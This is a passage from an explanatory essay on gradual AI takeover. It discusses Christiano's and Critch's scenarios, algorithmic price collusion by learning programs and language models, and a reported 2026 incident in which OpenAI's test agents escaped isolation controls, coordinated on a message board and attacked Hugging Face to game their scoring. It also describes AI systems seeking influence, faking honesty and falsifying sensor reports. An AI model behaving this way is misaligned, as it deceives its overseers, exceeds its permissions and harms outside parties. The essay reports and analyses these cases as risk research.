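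Leaving Facebook also seems to make people slightly happier. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a deactivation study during the 2022 French presidential election and pools its results with those of earlier studies. On average, deactivation raised well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. People who left also knew less about the news. These studies measure the effect of the whole service, including messages from friends, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from ranking.

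People in such studies still want to be paid to leave. Economists usually take this as a sign that a product is good for its users, since people would not need to be paid to give up something that made their lives worse. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested that reasoning on American college students. They asked how much a student would need to be paid to quit TikTok or Instagram alone for four weeks, and then how much if everyone taking part at the same university had been asked to quit too. Finally, they offered students the chance to have everyone's account deactivated, including their own.

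The questions involved real money. A computer would draw an amount to offer a selected student, who would get it only if they had already agreed to quit for less. Students who exaggerated how much they needed therefore risked losing a payment they would have accepted.

| Average amounts for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they wanted if the others had been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
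| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Take a world without TikTok as zero. Let *u*(1) be the value to a student of using TikTok while others use it, and *u*(0) the value of staying off it while others use it. The student will use TikTok if *u*(1) is greater than *u*(0), but will wish that it did not exist if *u*(1) is below zero. Both are true whenever

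*u*(0) < *u*(1) < 0.

With the average TikTok figures, *u*(1) is −$24, so using TikTok is bad for the student. Quitting alone would make the student another $55 worse off, so *u*(0) is −$79.

A product can spread even though many of its users would prefer it not to exist. At first only a few people use it, and everyone else loses nothing by ignoring it. As more people join, those who stay out begin to miss jokes, plans and gossip, so some of them join too, which makes staying out harder for the rest. This can happen without anyone being fooled or addicted, and without a rival app that everyone would like better. When asked why they still used the apps, students most often cited fear of missing out. An earlier draft found that even students without accounts would pay $67 for others to quit TikTok and $39 for others to quit Instagram, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product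 Markets Become Collective Traps*.

A company can profit from this by making life harder for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles. The green bubbles don't improve the iPhone, but some people may buy one to avoid the stigma of having their messages appear in green.

The researchers asked users of navigation apps such as Google Maps the same questions, and on average students valued having those apps around. This makes it less likely that the students simply disliked technology companies or misunderstood the questions. It also shows that a product can be almost universal without trapping people. Those who navigate with a paper map don't lose much when their friends use Google Maps. AI could trap people and companies if those without it became worse off as others adopted it, but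 its popularity alone would not be evidence of a trap.

The dollar figures describe a narrow group. The main analysis used 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, mostly women. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users asked to take part agreed, and those who refused may value the apps more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Many participants also doubted that a university-wide deactivation would happen. The averages are therefore uncertain, especially the $6 for Instagram, but they are good evidence that such traps exist. Bursztyn and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion in the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025.

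### Effects on individuals and on society

An experiment on individuals compares two groups living in the same society, so it can't detect changes that ranking has made to life for both groups. For example, the Polish party that blamed Facebook for its negative campaigning would have reached users of ranked and chronological feeds with the same harsh speeches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ranking makes everyone ten points more hostile by changing how politicians talk, and makes people who use the ranked feed one additional point more hostile. An experiment that moved some of them to a chronological feed would find a difference of only one point.

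Posts are part of this shared environment too, so a user who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who learned to write for a ranked one. Party loyalty may also take years to change, while the experiments last weeks or months. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests this may be why X's feed shifted opinions on current issues but not party allegiance. Li and colleagues note that even modest effects may matter if they persist or spread across a large population. For example, a barely visible shift in each voter could decide a close election.

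These are good reasons to think that experiments on individuals could miss an important effect, but they are not evidence that the effect exists. The ten points in the example could just as well be zero, or ranking could make people less hostile overall if journalists and opponents respond well to what they see online. Someone could use the same argument to defend any claim about a hidden effect, however large, so the claim needs its own evidence. Researchers could look for the effect by changing the feed for whole towns or universities and comparing them with others, but each town or university would count as only one case, so they would need many. Bursztyn and colleagues proposed deactivating accounts across a university, but they used the proposal to find out what students would pay, not to measure how campus life changed.

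Ranking strongly affects what people see and, on Facebook and Instagram, how long they stay. In experiments lasting a few weeks or months, its measured effects on political attitudes are small or undetectable. This gives little support to the idea that feeds control what people believe, or to predictions about AI that rest on that idea. The evidence is better for the part of the comparison about adoption, since many students were using apps that they would have paid to have everyone quit. If AI spread in this way, it could become hard to give up even if it changed no one's mind about whether it was a good idea.

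## How AI systems could gain influence without a plan

Christiano and Critch have each tried to explain how AI systems could end up with most of the influence in a society without anyone intending it. Christiano's 2019 account starts with people training powerful systems on goals they can measure, and Critch's 2021 account starts with companies that automate because their competitors do. Both are thought experiments, so their value depends on whether each step would plausibly lead to the next.

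### Goals that are easy to measure

Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try a hundred messages, see which ones work and send more of those. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because there is no quick way to tell which advice was right. *What failure looks like* begins with this contrast. Institutions already tend to pursue what they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency by letting them search through far more strategies than people could try. He gives four examples of proxy goals that eventually stop matching what people wanted.

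| Who pursues the goal | What they can measure | How AI systems eventually achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Profit | Manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft |
| Advisers to investors | Whether investors believe their money is changing the world | Persuading them that it is |
| Police | Complaints, and how safe people say they feel | Suppressing complaints, hiding failures, coercing citizens |
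| Legislators | Whether they seem to be solving problems | Telling convincing stories and making real problems harder to see |

Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric failed in a similar way, but the company's managers could see the fault and correct it. Christiano expects corrections to work for a while with AI too, as people improve bad proxies and add rules against the worst abuses. But as the economy becomes more complicated, people will need AI systems to find and fix the faults. Those systems will also have measurable goals, such as fewer reported problems, and can fail in the same way as the systems they monitor.

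In a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gave some reasons people might lose track of what AI systems were doing. The systems would be fast and numerous, and each would have seen far more data about its own field than any person. Deploying an AI system today often requires understanding the task quite well, but companies could automate deployment too.

Christiano (2021) imagines the process in more detail in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. AI systems run factories, choose investments and design military drones. People can no longer judge a factory design by studying it, so they rely on results, such as profits and popular products. At first some of the systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take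 a city because the messages coming out of it are still reassuring. People fix each fault by penalising systems for frauds discovered later, training them on corrected accounts, and adding satellites and cameras.

These repairs work for years, but they all train the systems to avoid reports of trouble, which is not quite the same as avoiding trouble. Eventually machines build the sensors and enforce the rules, and people can't tell whether a factory makes weapons without asking another AI system. Some watchdog systems always raise alarms they can't explain, so people stop listening to them. Finally the machines seize the sensors and data centres, stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and replace the incoming data with false reports that score perfectly on the measure people gave them.

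Christiano says this story differs from his forecast because alignment is harder than he expects, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, he described a quieter failure as his default picture. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens, and can't work out whom to hold responsible.

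Such a failure might be hard to recognise because people really would get richer for a while. Christiano acknowledges that they could also reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

Facebook's experience supports the claim that proxies go wrong, but Christiano has much less evidence that people will eventually be unable to correct them. AI systems might also help people check other AI systems, and he acknowledges that a lot depends on how well this works.

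### Systems that expand their own influence

In the second part of his 2019 account, Christiano considers systems that do not pursue the proxy at all. Developers train an AI system by trying out huge numbers of possible behaviours and keeping those that score well. Suppose one bookkeeping program aims to keep accurate accounts, while another aims to run as many departments as possible and keeps accurate accounts because the company would otherwise replace it. Both get full marks for accuracy, so the developers can't use that test to work out which one they have.

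Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking programs. They may be more common than programs that pursue the goal developers intend, because influence is useful for many other goals too. However, training changes a system gradually, so the system may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. This only partly reassures Christiano, because later in training a little more influence-seeking might raise the score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal. In 2019 he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

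Influence-seeking behavior could be difficult to remove from AI systems. If a company gives more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes a good way to gain influence. A test for honesty works only if the people running it know something that the system doesn't. Christiano compares such safeguards to an immune system. Once AI systems can outthink people, people will have to automate the safeguards, and the automated safeguards may start to seek influence too.

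The argument doesn't depend on how current AI systems learn. Engineers who repeatedly adjust an automated company and keep whatever makes it grow are also searching through many designs, and they could also end up with one that expands for its own sake. Influence here means more than skill at persuading people. A comment on Christiano's post accused a Vox article of assuming it meant only that. Living things have evolved to survive and spread by whatever means work, and the comment warned that for AI systems those means could include robot armies.

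### How a slow build-up ends suddenly

An influence-seeking system does best by being useful while people can still switch it off, but some systems will stop cooperating too early and get caught. Christiano imagines an automated corporation that takes the money and runs, and a law-enforcement system that seizes resources to avoid being shut down. An observer might struggle to tell whether the law-enforcement system had a poor measure of crime or had never aimed to reduce crime at all, and Christiano doesn't think there is a clear line between the two.

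If people stop every small failure promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one, and it might take a medium-sized failure to persuade them to pay for an expensive solution.

While society could still recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems go wrong together, a system that broke the rules would probably lose whatever influence it had gained. Once society could no longer recover, the system might gain more by breaking the rules, because the people who would have shut it down depend on other systems that are failing at the same time. This shift may happen without any change in the system's goal, because it depends on how well people can manage without AI. A company that tested only its AI systems might not notice it.

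A breakdown could begin without any system choosing the moment. Suppose a cyberattack cuts the power to several ports. Shipping software then has to operate in conditions unlike any in its training and sends goods to the wrong places, which disrupts the software that orders food for supermarkets. Shoppers panic and empty the shelves. All of this could happen in an ordinary accident, after which people might rebuild. In Christiano's version they can't, because the breakdown leaves behind influence-seeking systems that are too sophisticated for them to remove.

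For the sudden ending to happen, some systems must therefore not only have badly chosen goals but also value influence and recognise when the usual penalties no longer apply. Even without a sudden breakdown, though, people could find it hard to take back control. One reason Christiano gave Filan is that there may be nothing else that does the work nearly as well. The other is that the AI systems may be able to stop anyone who tries to replace them. He imagined 10 billion people living among 100 billion AI systems, each about as capable as a human.

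### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story centred on competition between companies. A multipolar world has several powerful AI actors and no single dominant one. In Critch's story, a network of automated companies, which he calls the production web, develops in stages.

1. Technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow, messages and working relationships, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff and even settle quarrels.
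2. Firms that don't use the software fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes including chief executives.
3. The most automated firms negotiate faster than the others and increasingly trade among themselves. They include mines, builders, utilities and robotic factories that can make almost anything, so together they no longer need outside suppliers.
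4. One firm develops a version that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who receive generous payoffs.
5. Banks run by people are too slow for these firms, which switch to digital currencies and leave regulators without a paper trail. The firms sell excellent goods very cheaply, so lawyers can't show that they harm consumers.
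6. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people can't live without them.
7. The companies no longer need to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can't survive.

Critch then changes the details, but people end up in the same position each time. In one version, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and grow rich, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Another version takes about two years and begins when a company gives away bargaining software to promote its digital currency.

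He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whichever agents carry it out. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend wanders off, the rest keep going and she catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

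Critch suggests that processes like this have a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations from their course, much as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. In the production web, that loop is competitive pressure. A company that slows down to keep people involved loses business to one that doesn't, so stopping one company or retraining one AI system changes little. Students who used TikTok but would have paid for everyone to quit were in a similar position, since each had a reason to stay while the others did.

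The agents can also be people. Critch imagines two countries that each promise to answer any attack with annihilation and build a system to detect attacks. If one system malfunctions, the result is the same whether a computer launches the weapons or officers launch them on the computer's advice. Better detectors would help, and so would an agreement that reduced the countries' threats.

Critch therefore recommends two remedies for the production web. Developers could give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside. Governments and companies could also reduce competitive pressure and find ways to cooperate. He says both are arguably necessary, and admits that nobody has yet worked out how much competitive pressure is tolerable.

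This scenario depends on companies quickly adopting whatever is most efficient, but a large company with little competition can stay inefficient for decades, and customers may refuse to deal with machines. These delays wouldn't necessarily stop the process, but they would give people more time to respond.

### The arithmetic of selection

Faster-growing companies can come to hold most of an economy without taking anything from the slower ones. Let *x* be the fraction of a society's resources that AI systems manage, and suppose that people manage the rest. AI-managed resources grow at a rate *a* each year and the others at a rate *b*. After a year the two amounts are in the ratio *x*(1+*a*) to (1−*x*)(1+*b*). The odds, *x*/(1−*x*), have therefore been multiplied by

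(1+*a*)/(1+*b*),

and the same thing happens every year. At 1% the odds are 1 to 99, and at half they are 1 to 1, so they have to grow 99-fold. The number of years this takes is

*t* = ln 99 / ln[(1+*a*)/(1+*b*)].

If AI systems start out managing 1% of all resources, and that share grows at 10% a year while the rest grows at 5%, the ratio of AI-managed resources to the rest rises by about 4.8% a year. AI systems would then manage half of all resources after about 99 years. If AI-managed resources grew at 20% a year instead, it would take about 34 years.

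| Growth of AI-managed resources | Growth of the rest | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | 253 | 485 | 970 |
| 10% | 5% | 52 | 99 | 198 |
| 20% | 5% | 18 | 34 | 69 |
| 50% | 5% | 7 | 13 | 26 |
| 100% | 5% | 4 | 7 | 14 |

The model does not include the AI systems' goals. An AI system that faithfully reinvested its owner's money would increase *x* as much as one that wanted influence for itself. A pension fund that uses AI to manage its investments, for example, still belongs to its members. The calculation therefore shows how resources could shift without a plan, but not whether people would lose control of them.

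It also makes assumptions that may not hold. It assumes that the growth gap will last, although fast-growing companies usually slow down as they run short of customers, land or electricity. It assumes that no tax will offset the gap. With growth of 10% against 5%, an annual tax of about 4.5% on everything AI systems managed would stop their share from rising. Finally, it assumes that no one will intervene, for example with a law limiting what AI systems may own or manage.

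The model also assumes that companies don't copy each other. If slower companies copied what made the others grow, no company would pull far ahead, which could protect the slower ones. But if they did it by handing their own management to AI, *x* would rise much faster than in the table, and the shift from people to machines would speed up.

At ordinary growth rates the shift takes generations, but Christiano expects it to happen much faster. He told Filan that the cost of running an AI system tends to halve in about a year. Once AI systems could replace workers, doubling their number would eventually be almost like doubling the number of people, although he expects bottlenecks to reduce the effect. The 100% annual growth in the last row of the table would require most of those bottlenecks to disappear.

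### Where would an aligned firm go wrong?

In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano asked at what point an aligned firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. He argued that such a firm would automate completely, trade with the other automated firms and produce as efficiently as they did. Competition would force it to produce and invest, but would not determine who benefited from the proceeds. If oxygen were running out, the firm's AI systems should work as hard to secure oxygen for people as to secure electricity for factories. Christiano also wondered why an aligned chief executive would not simply tell the board what was going wrong.

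Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives practically zero. Small faults could compound in the same way if each carries over into the next decision and nobody corrects it.

Critch then described how a board might stop correcting its automated chief executive. At first the executive meets regularly with the directors to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without checking with them. The executive may warn that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this. On his account, the executive has followed its instructions, and the boards have failed to bargain with one another.

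Christiano would call that executive misaligned, because he considers a system misaligned if it keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting further from what they really want. He also thought that keeping human values would cost a company very little. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of income and someone else reinvests only 95%, spending the rest on what people need. Christiano estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the loss is closer to a third, which makes his argument stronger.

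Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could bring a larger advantage early on. He imagined two rival countries that both want to preserve those values. Some companies in one of them begin to put efficiency first, too subtly to alarm the regulators. That country pulls ahead, so the other lets its own companies do the same. Christiano asked why such companies would beat others that invested just as much but cared about people. Critch replied that the easiest way to gain influence would often be to copy or invest in the ruthless companies, which explains how their advantage would spread but not why they would have one in the first place.

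The disagreement over whether this is a problem of competition or of misalignment may come down to how much work it takes to check an AI system properly. If a few people could do it in a couple of days, the system would be only slightly misaligned, and skipping the check would be mostly a failure of competition. If the check took a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the problem would look much more like ordinary misalignment.

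Governments could also step in. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the United States, its allies and China accounted for about two fifths of the world's economy and an even larger share of its AI industry, so a few governments could force a slowdown if they agreed on one. Honest AI advisers would warn these leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch was less confident that governments would act in time. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity went extinct. He gave a takeover by a single AI at most about a 3% chance. Both estimates were personal judgments.

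Critch did not produce a detailed case in which well-aligned firms ruined their own shareholders, so the production web is weak evidence that the danger would remain if alignment were solved. People still disagree about that broader question. But his account of the boards plausibly explains why companies might accept worse alignment than they would if their rivals were more careful. The participant who trusted governments also thought competition was the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

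### Why the speed of AI progress matters

Slower AI progress could make failures involving many actors more important relative to takeover by a single system. A lone AI has its best chance if its abilities jump so quickly that no rival system is close and nobody has time to react. With slower progress, rivals keep up and people learn from smaller failures. The extra time also helps against the production web, because governments and companies have longer to reach agreements. It may help less than it does against a lone AI, though, because competition keeps pushing companies to automate throughout.

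Suppose, with invented numbers, that fast progress carries a 10% risk of takeover by one system and a 4% risk of a failure with many actors, and that slow progress reduces these to 1% and 2%. The many-actor failure becomes half as likely, but its share of the total risk rises from less than a third to two thirds. The argument is therefore a reason to give that failure a larger share of attention if progress is slow, not a reason to want faster progress. Christiano wrote that his 2021 story would be significantly less frightening if AI developed much more slowly, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

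A slow failure also requires people to make more mistakes. They have to keep installing AI systems for years, through a series of accidents, when they could still stop. Competition does not always override an obvious danger. States with nuclear weapons, for example, did not keep using them in every war where they might have gained a temporary advantage. The danger in the production web would be less obvious, because for most of the story people would be getting cheaper goods and better homes.

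Even a "slow" transition might be short. Christiano told Filan that his best guess was one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. *What failure looks like* says that if progress is fast enough, the same basic problems could arise inside a single AI laboratory before its systems spread through the economy.

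## What interacting algorithms and AI agents have done so far

Critch's production web depends on automated companies together producing an outcome that nobody asked any of them for. The best evidence that software can do this comes from algorithms that set prices.

### How prices rise without an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns €100 a day if both charge a low, competitive price, and €150 if both charge a high price. A station that undercuts its high-priced rival earns €190 a day until the rival responds, and after that both charge the low price for good. If the rival takes a day to respond, undercutting brings in an extra €40 once and then costs €50 every day.

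Let *δ* be the value today of a euro earned tomorrow. Keeping the price high is worth 150/(1−*δ*) in total, and undercutting is worth 190 + 100*δ*/(1−*δ*). The high price therefore lasts if

*δ* ≥ (190 − 150)/(190 − 100) ≈ 0.44.

Any owner who cares about next month's profits passes this test easily. People find it harder to notice every price cut and to trust a rival to keep its own price up. Software makes price cuts easy to notice. If a rival's software matched a price cut within an hour, undercutting would earn less than €2 in that time. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level because each expects a price cut to bring punishment, although they have never agreed on anything.

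Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would discover this by trial and error. Their programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates of how profitable each action will be in each situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices that two competing programs had charged in the previous round. With 15 prices to choose from, each program had 225 possible situations and 3,375 estimates. After every round it updated one of them:

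new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate for the next situation).

The learning rate, *α*, determines how much a single result changes the estimate. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to those with the highest estimates. They had no information about demand, could not message each other, and were not instructed to cooperate.

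The researchers measured the outcome by the profit gain,

Δ = (*π* − *π*ᴺ)/(*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ),

where *π* is the average profit, *π*ᴺ the profit under competition and *π*ᴹ the profit if the firms acted as a monopoly. Across the settings they tried, the programs ended up 70% to 90% of the way from competition to monopoly. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), a replication that rewrote the simulation in another programming language, reached the same range.

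High prices alone don't prove collusion, because programs that have learned badly might also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore removed conditions that collusion depends on. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish a price cut, priced roughly competitively. When programs gave future profits much less weight, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. With both conditions in place, programs responded to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, and prices then gradually returned to their old level.

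The programs learned slowly, though, and at a mid-range setting they needed about 850,000 rounds to stabilize. A shop that changed its prices ten times a day would need more than 230 years to complete that many rounds, although prices in the simulation began to rise much earlier.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel. The same data also let a station's software track rivals' prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the data to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017.

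The researchers could not see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They tracked how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviors changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met the test, most of them in summer 2017.

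Stations that adopted the software might have earned more anyway, for example because they had better managers. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a decision at headquarters is unlikely to depend on conditions at one station. They estimated that the software raised margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price, by about 15%.

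Stations without local competitors gained nothing from adopting the software. If it had merely predicted demand better, they should have gained too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, to almost 40% above those in areas where none had. After adopting, stations also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In an earlier version of the study (2021), margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, and eventually rose by 3.2 cents per litre. The delay is consistent with programs needing time to learn that undercutting is unprofitable.

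All of this rests on inferred adoption dates, and the researchers didn't know whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If the stations did, the supplier might have coordinated its customers, which would be closer to an ordinary cartel. Clark and Ershov knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or software firm. Studies of other markets also suggest that pricing software can raise prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites evidence of tacit collusion among sellers on Amazon, and a study in which faster pricing technology at some sellers raised prices at all of them. It cautions that most research covers markets with only two firms.

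### Language models that set prices

A business that used a language model to set prices could skip the long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told each of two models in ordinary language to maximise long-term profit. Neither was told whether its competitor was a computer, and the two could communicate only through their prices. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. In a 2026 revision, the researchers got similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

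The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but only the first brought profits close to a monopoly's. To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices, so worries about price wars were probably part of the cause. A manager could easily write the more harmful instruction without realising that it would affect competition.

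Other experiments suggest that this kind of collusion breaks down easily. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of sellers and the differences between them. "Patient" models had instructions to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
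| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |

A short-sighted seller gains more from undercutting, and a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably punish price cuts. A difference in model size had little effect because the larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed it. Fish and colleagues, by contrast, found that high prices survived when the firms used different pricing agents, so it is still unclear which differences matter. Prices in real markets will also depend on how much the sellers there differ. If most firms in an industry rented the same two or three models and gave them similar instructions, the first row of the table would be a better guide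 than the fifth.

Pricing algorithms are good evidence that systems can harm outsiders without anyone planning it, but weak evidence that people lose control of them, because the software did what its owners bought it to do and the extra money went to them. In Critch's story, a company that refuses to automate falls behind and the process continues without it. In the German results, by contrast, one station without the software was enough to keep margins from rising. But the station owners had no reason to give it up, and the drivers who paid more had no say in the decision.

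Competition authorities could step in, but most competition laws forbid agreements between sellers, and sellers who use pricing programs may not have made one. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish price cuts. Keppo and colleagues found that language models responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Neither remedy requires sellers to give up pricing software.

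### The 2010 Flash Crash

Interacting programs can also do damage quickly. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered most of that loss in about half an hour. US regulators later traced the fall to an investment firm's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and sold them on to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster still. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

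An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover. Some individual shares kept trading for several minutes at prices as low as a cent and as high as $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The explanation for the crash is still disputed. US prosecutors later charged a British trader who had placed large orders he didn't intend to carry out, so deliberate deception may have contributed.

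The crash supports the claim that a group of programs can fail in a way that nobody would predict by testing them separately. It also shows that recovery is much easier when somebody has built a way to pause. Pausing was practical here because the exchange could detect trouble within seconds and nobody urgently needed to trade that contract in the next five seconds. A similar pause would be much harder to arrange for software that controlled a power grid or a hospital.

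### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills under reduced safeguards, and the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published their own report the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

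OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them began using a message board that one agent had set up, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700, or 58% of those on the board, took part in the attack. Of the 533 active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

Nobody had told the agents to cooperate. Many had been given an impossible task by mistake and were looking for another way to get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mostly an attempt to learn how the automated scoring worked. The agents divided up the work, and one of them issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some risked their own scores on experiments to get information for the rest. Agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was unethical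 and outside their task. They expected the research into cheating to be widely useful, and they generally tended to help their peers. The researchers judged that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it had run for a very long time. The agents also duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict.

The incident happened too fast to be a good model of gradual takeover. The board grew from one agent's first message to a large attack in three days, and people found out soon afterwards. This is more like the case of many agents acting together in a day, so it supports concern about the number of systems more than concern about gradual change. The count of 1,200 agents may also mislead, because they ran on several OpenAI models and had very similar tasks, and so were not all independent opponents.

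CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. The company missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also didn't realise at first whose agents were responsible. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Detection therefore depended partly on the victim, which would be less reassuring if a future group of agents did harm that no particular victim could see.

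Stopping these agents caused little disruption because nobody relied on them. Activity on the board fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended, and no bank or supermarket had to close. The break-in is strong evidence that agents can coordinate without instructions, but little evidence of what would happen if people relied on such agents too heavily to switch them off.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the earlier warning signs. The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they said it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they marked.

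### A social network for AI agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026. It reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Far fewer agents were active than signed up. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted more than two million registered agents, whereas *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found about 185,000 active ones in the site's first eight months. Those agents wrote over 4 million posts and 19 million comments, an average of roughly 125 posts and comments per agent.

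*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 AI agents for a month and found that in some respects they behaved like people online. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. If this is right, a population of agents could drift towards whatever its members reward, much as political parties changed their posts to suit Facebook's ranking.

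But language models have learned from huge amounts of human writing, and they may imitate the look of an online community without interacting much. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises this possibility after looking for sustained back-and-forth conversation, which it treats as the ordinary meaning of social behaviour. It leaves open whether the site only thinly imitated human discussion or whether agents have a social life that looks very different from ours.

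It is also unclear how much of the activity on Moltbook came from the agents themselves, because people set them up and could tell them what to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Moltbook is therefore much weaker evidence than the Hugging Face incident, where investigators could read over a thousand full records of what the agents did. Moltbook's agents also controlled little that mattered, and a norm that spread among them would be more worrying among agents that approve loans.

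### Planning for many agents

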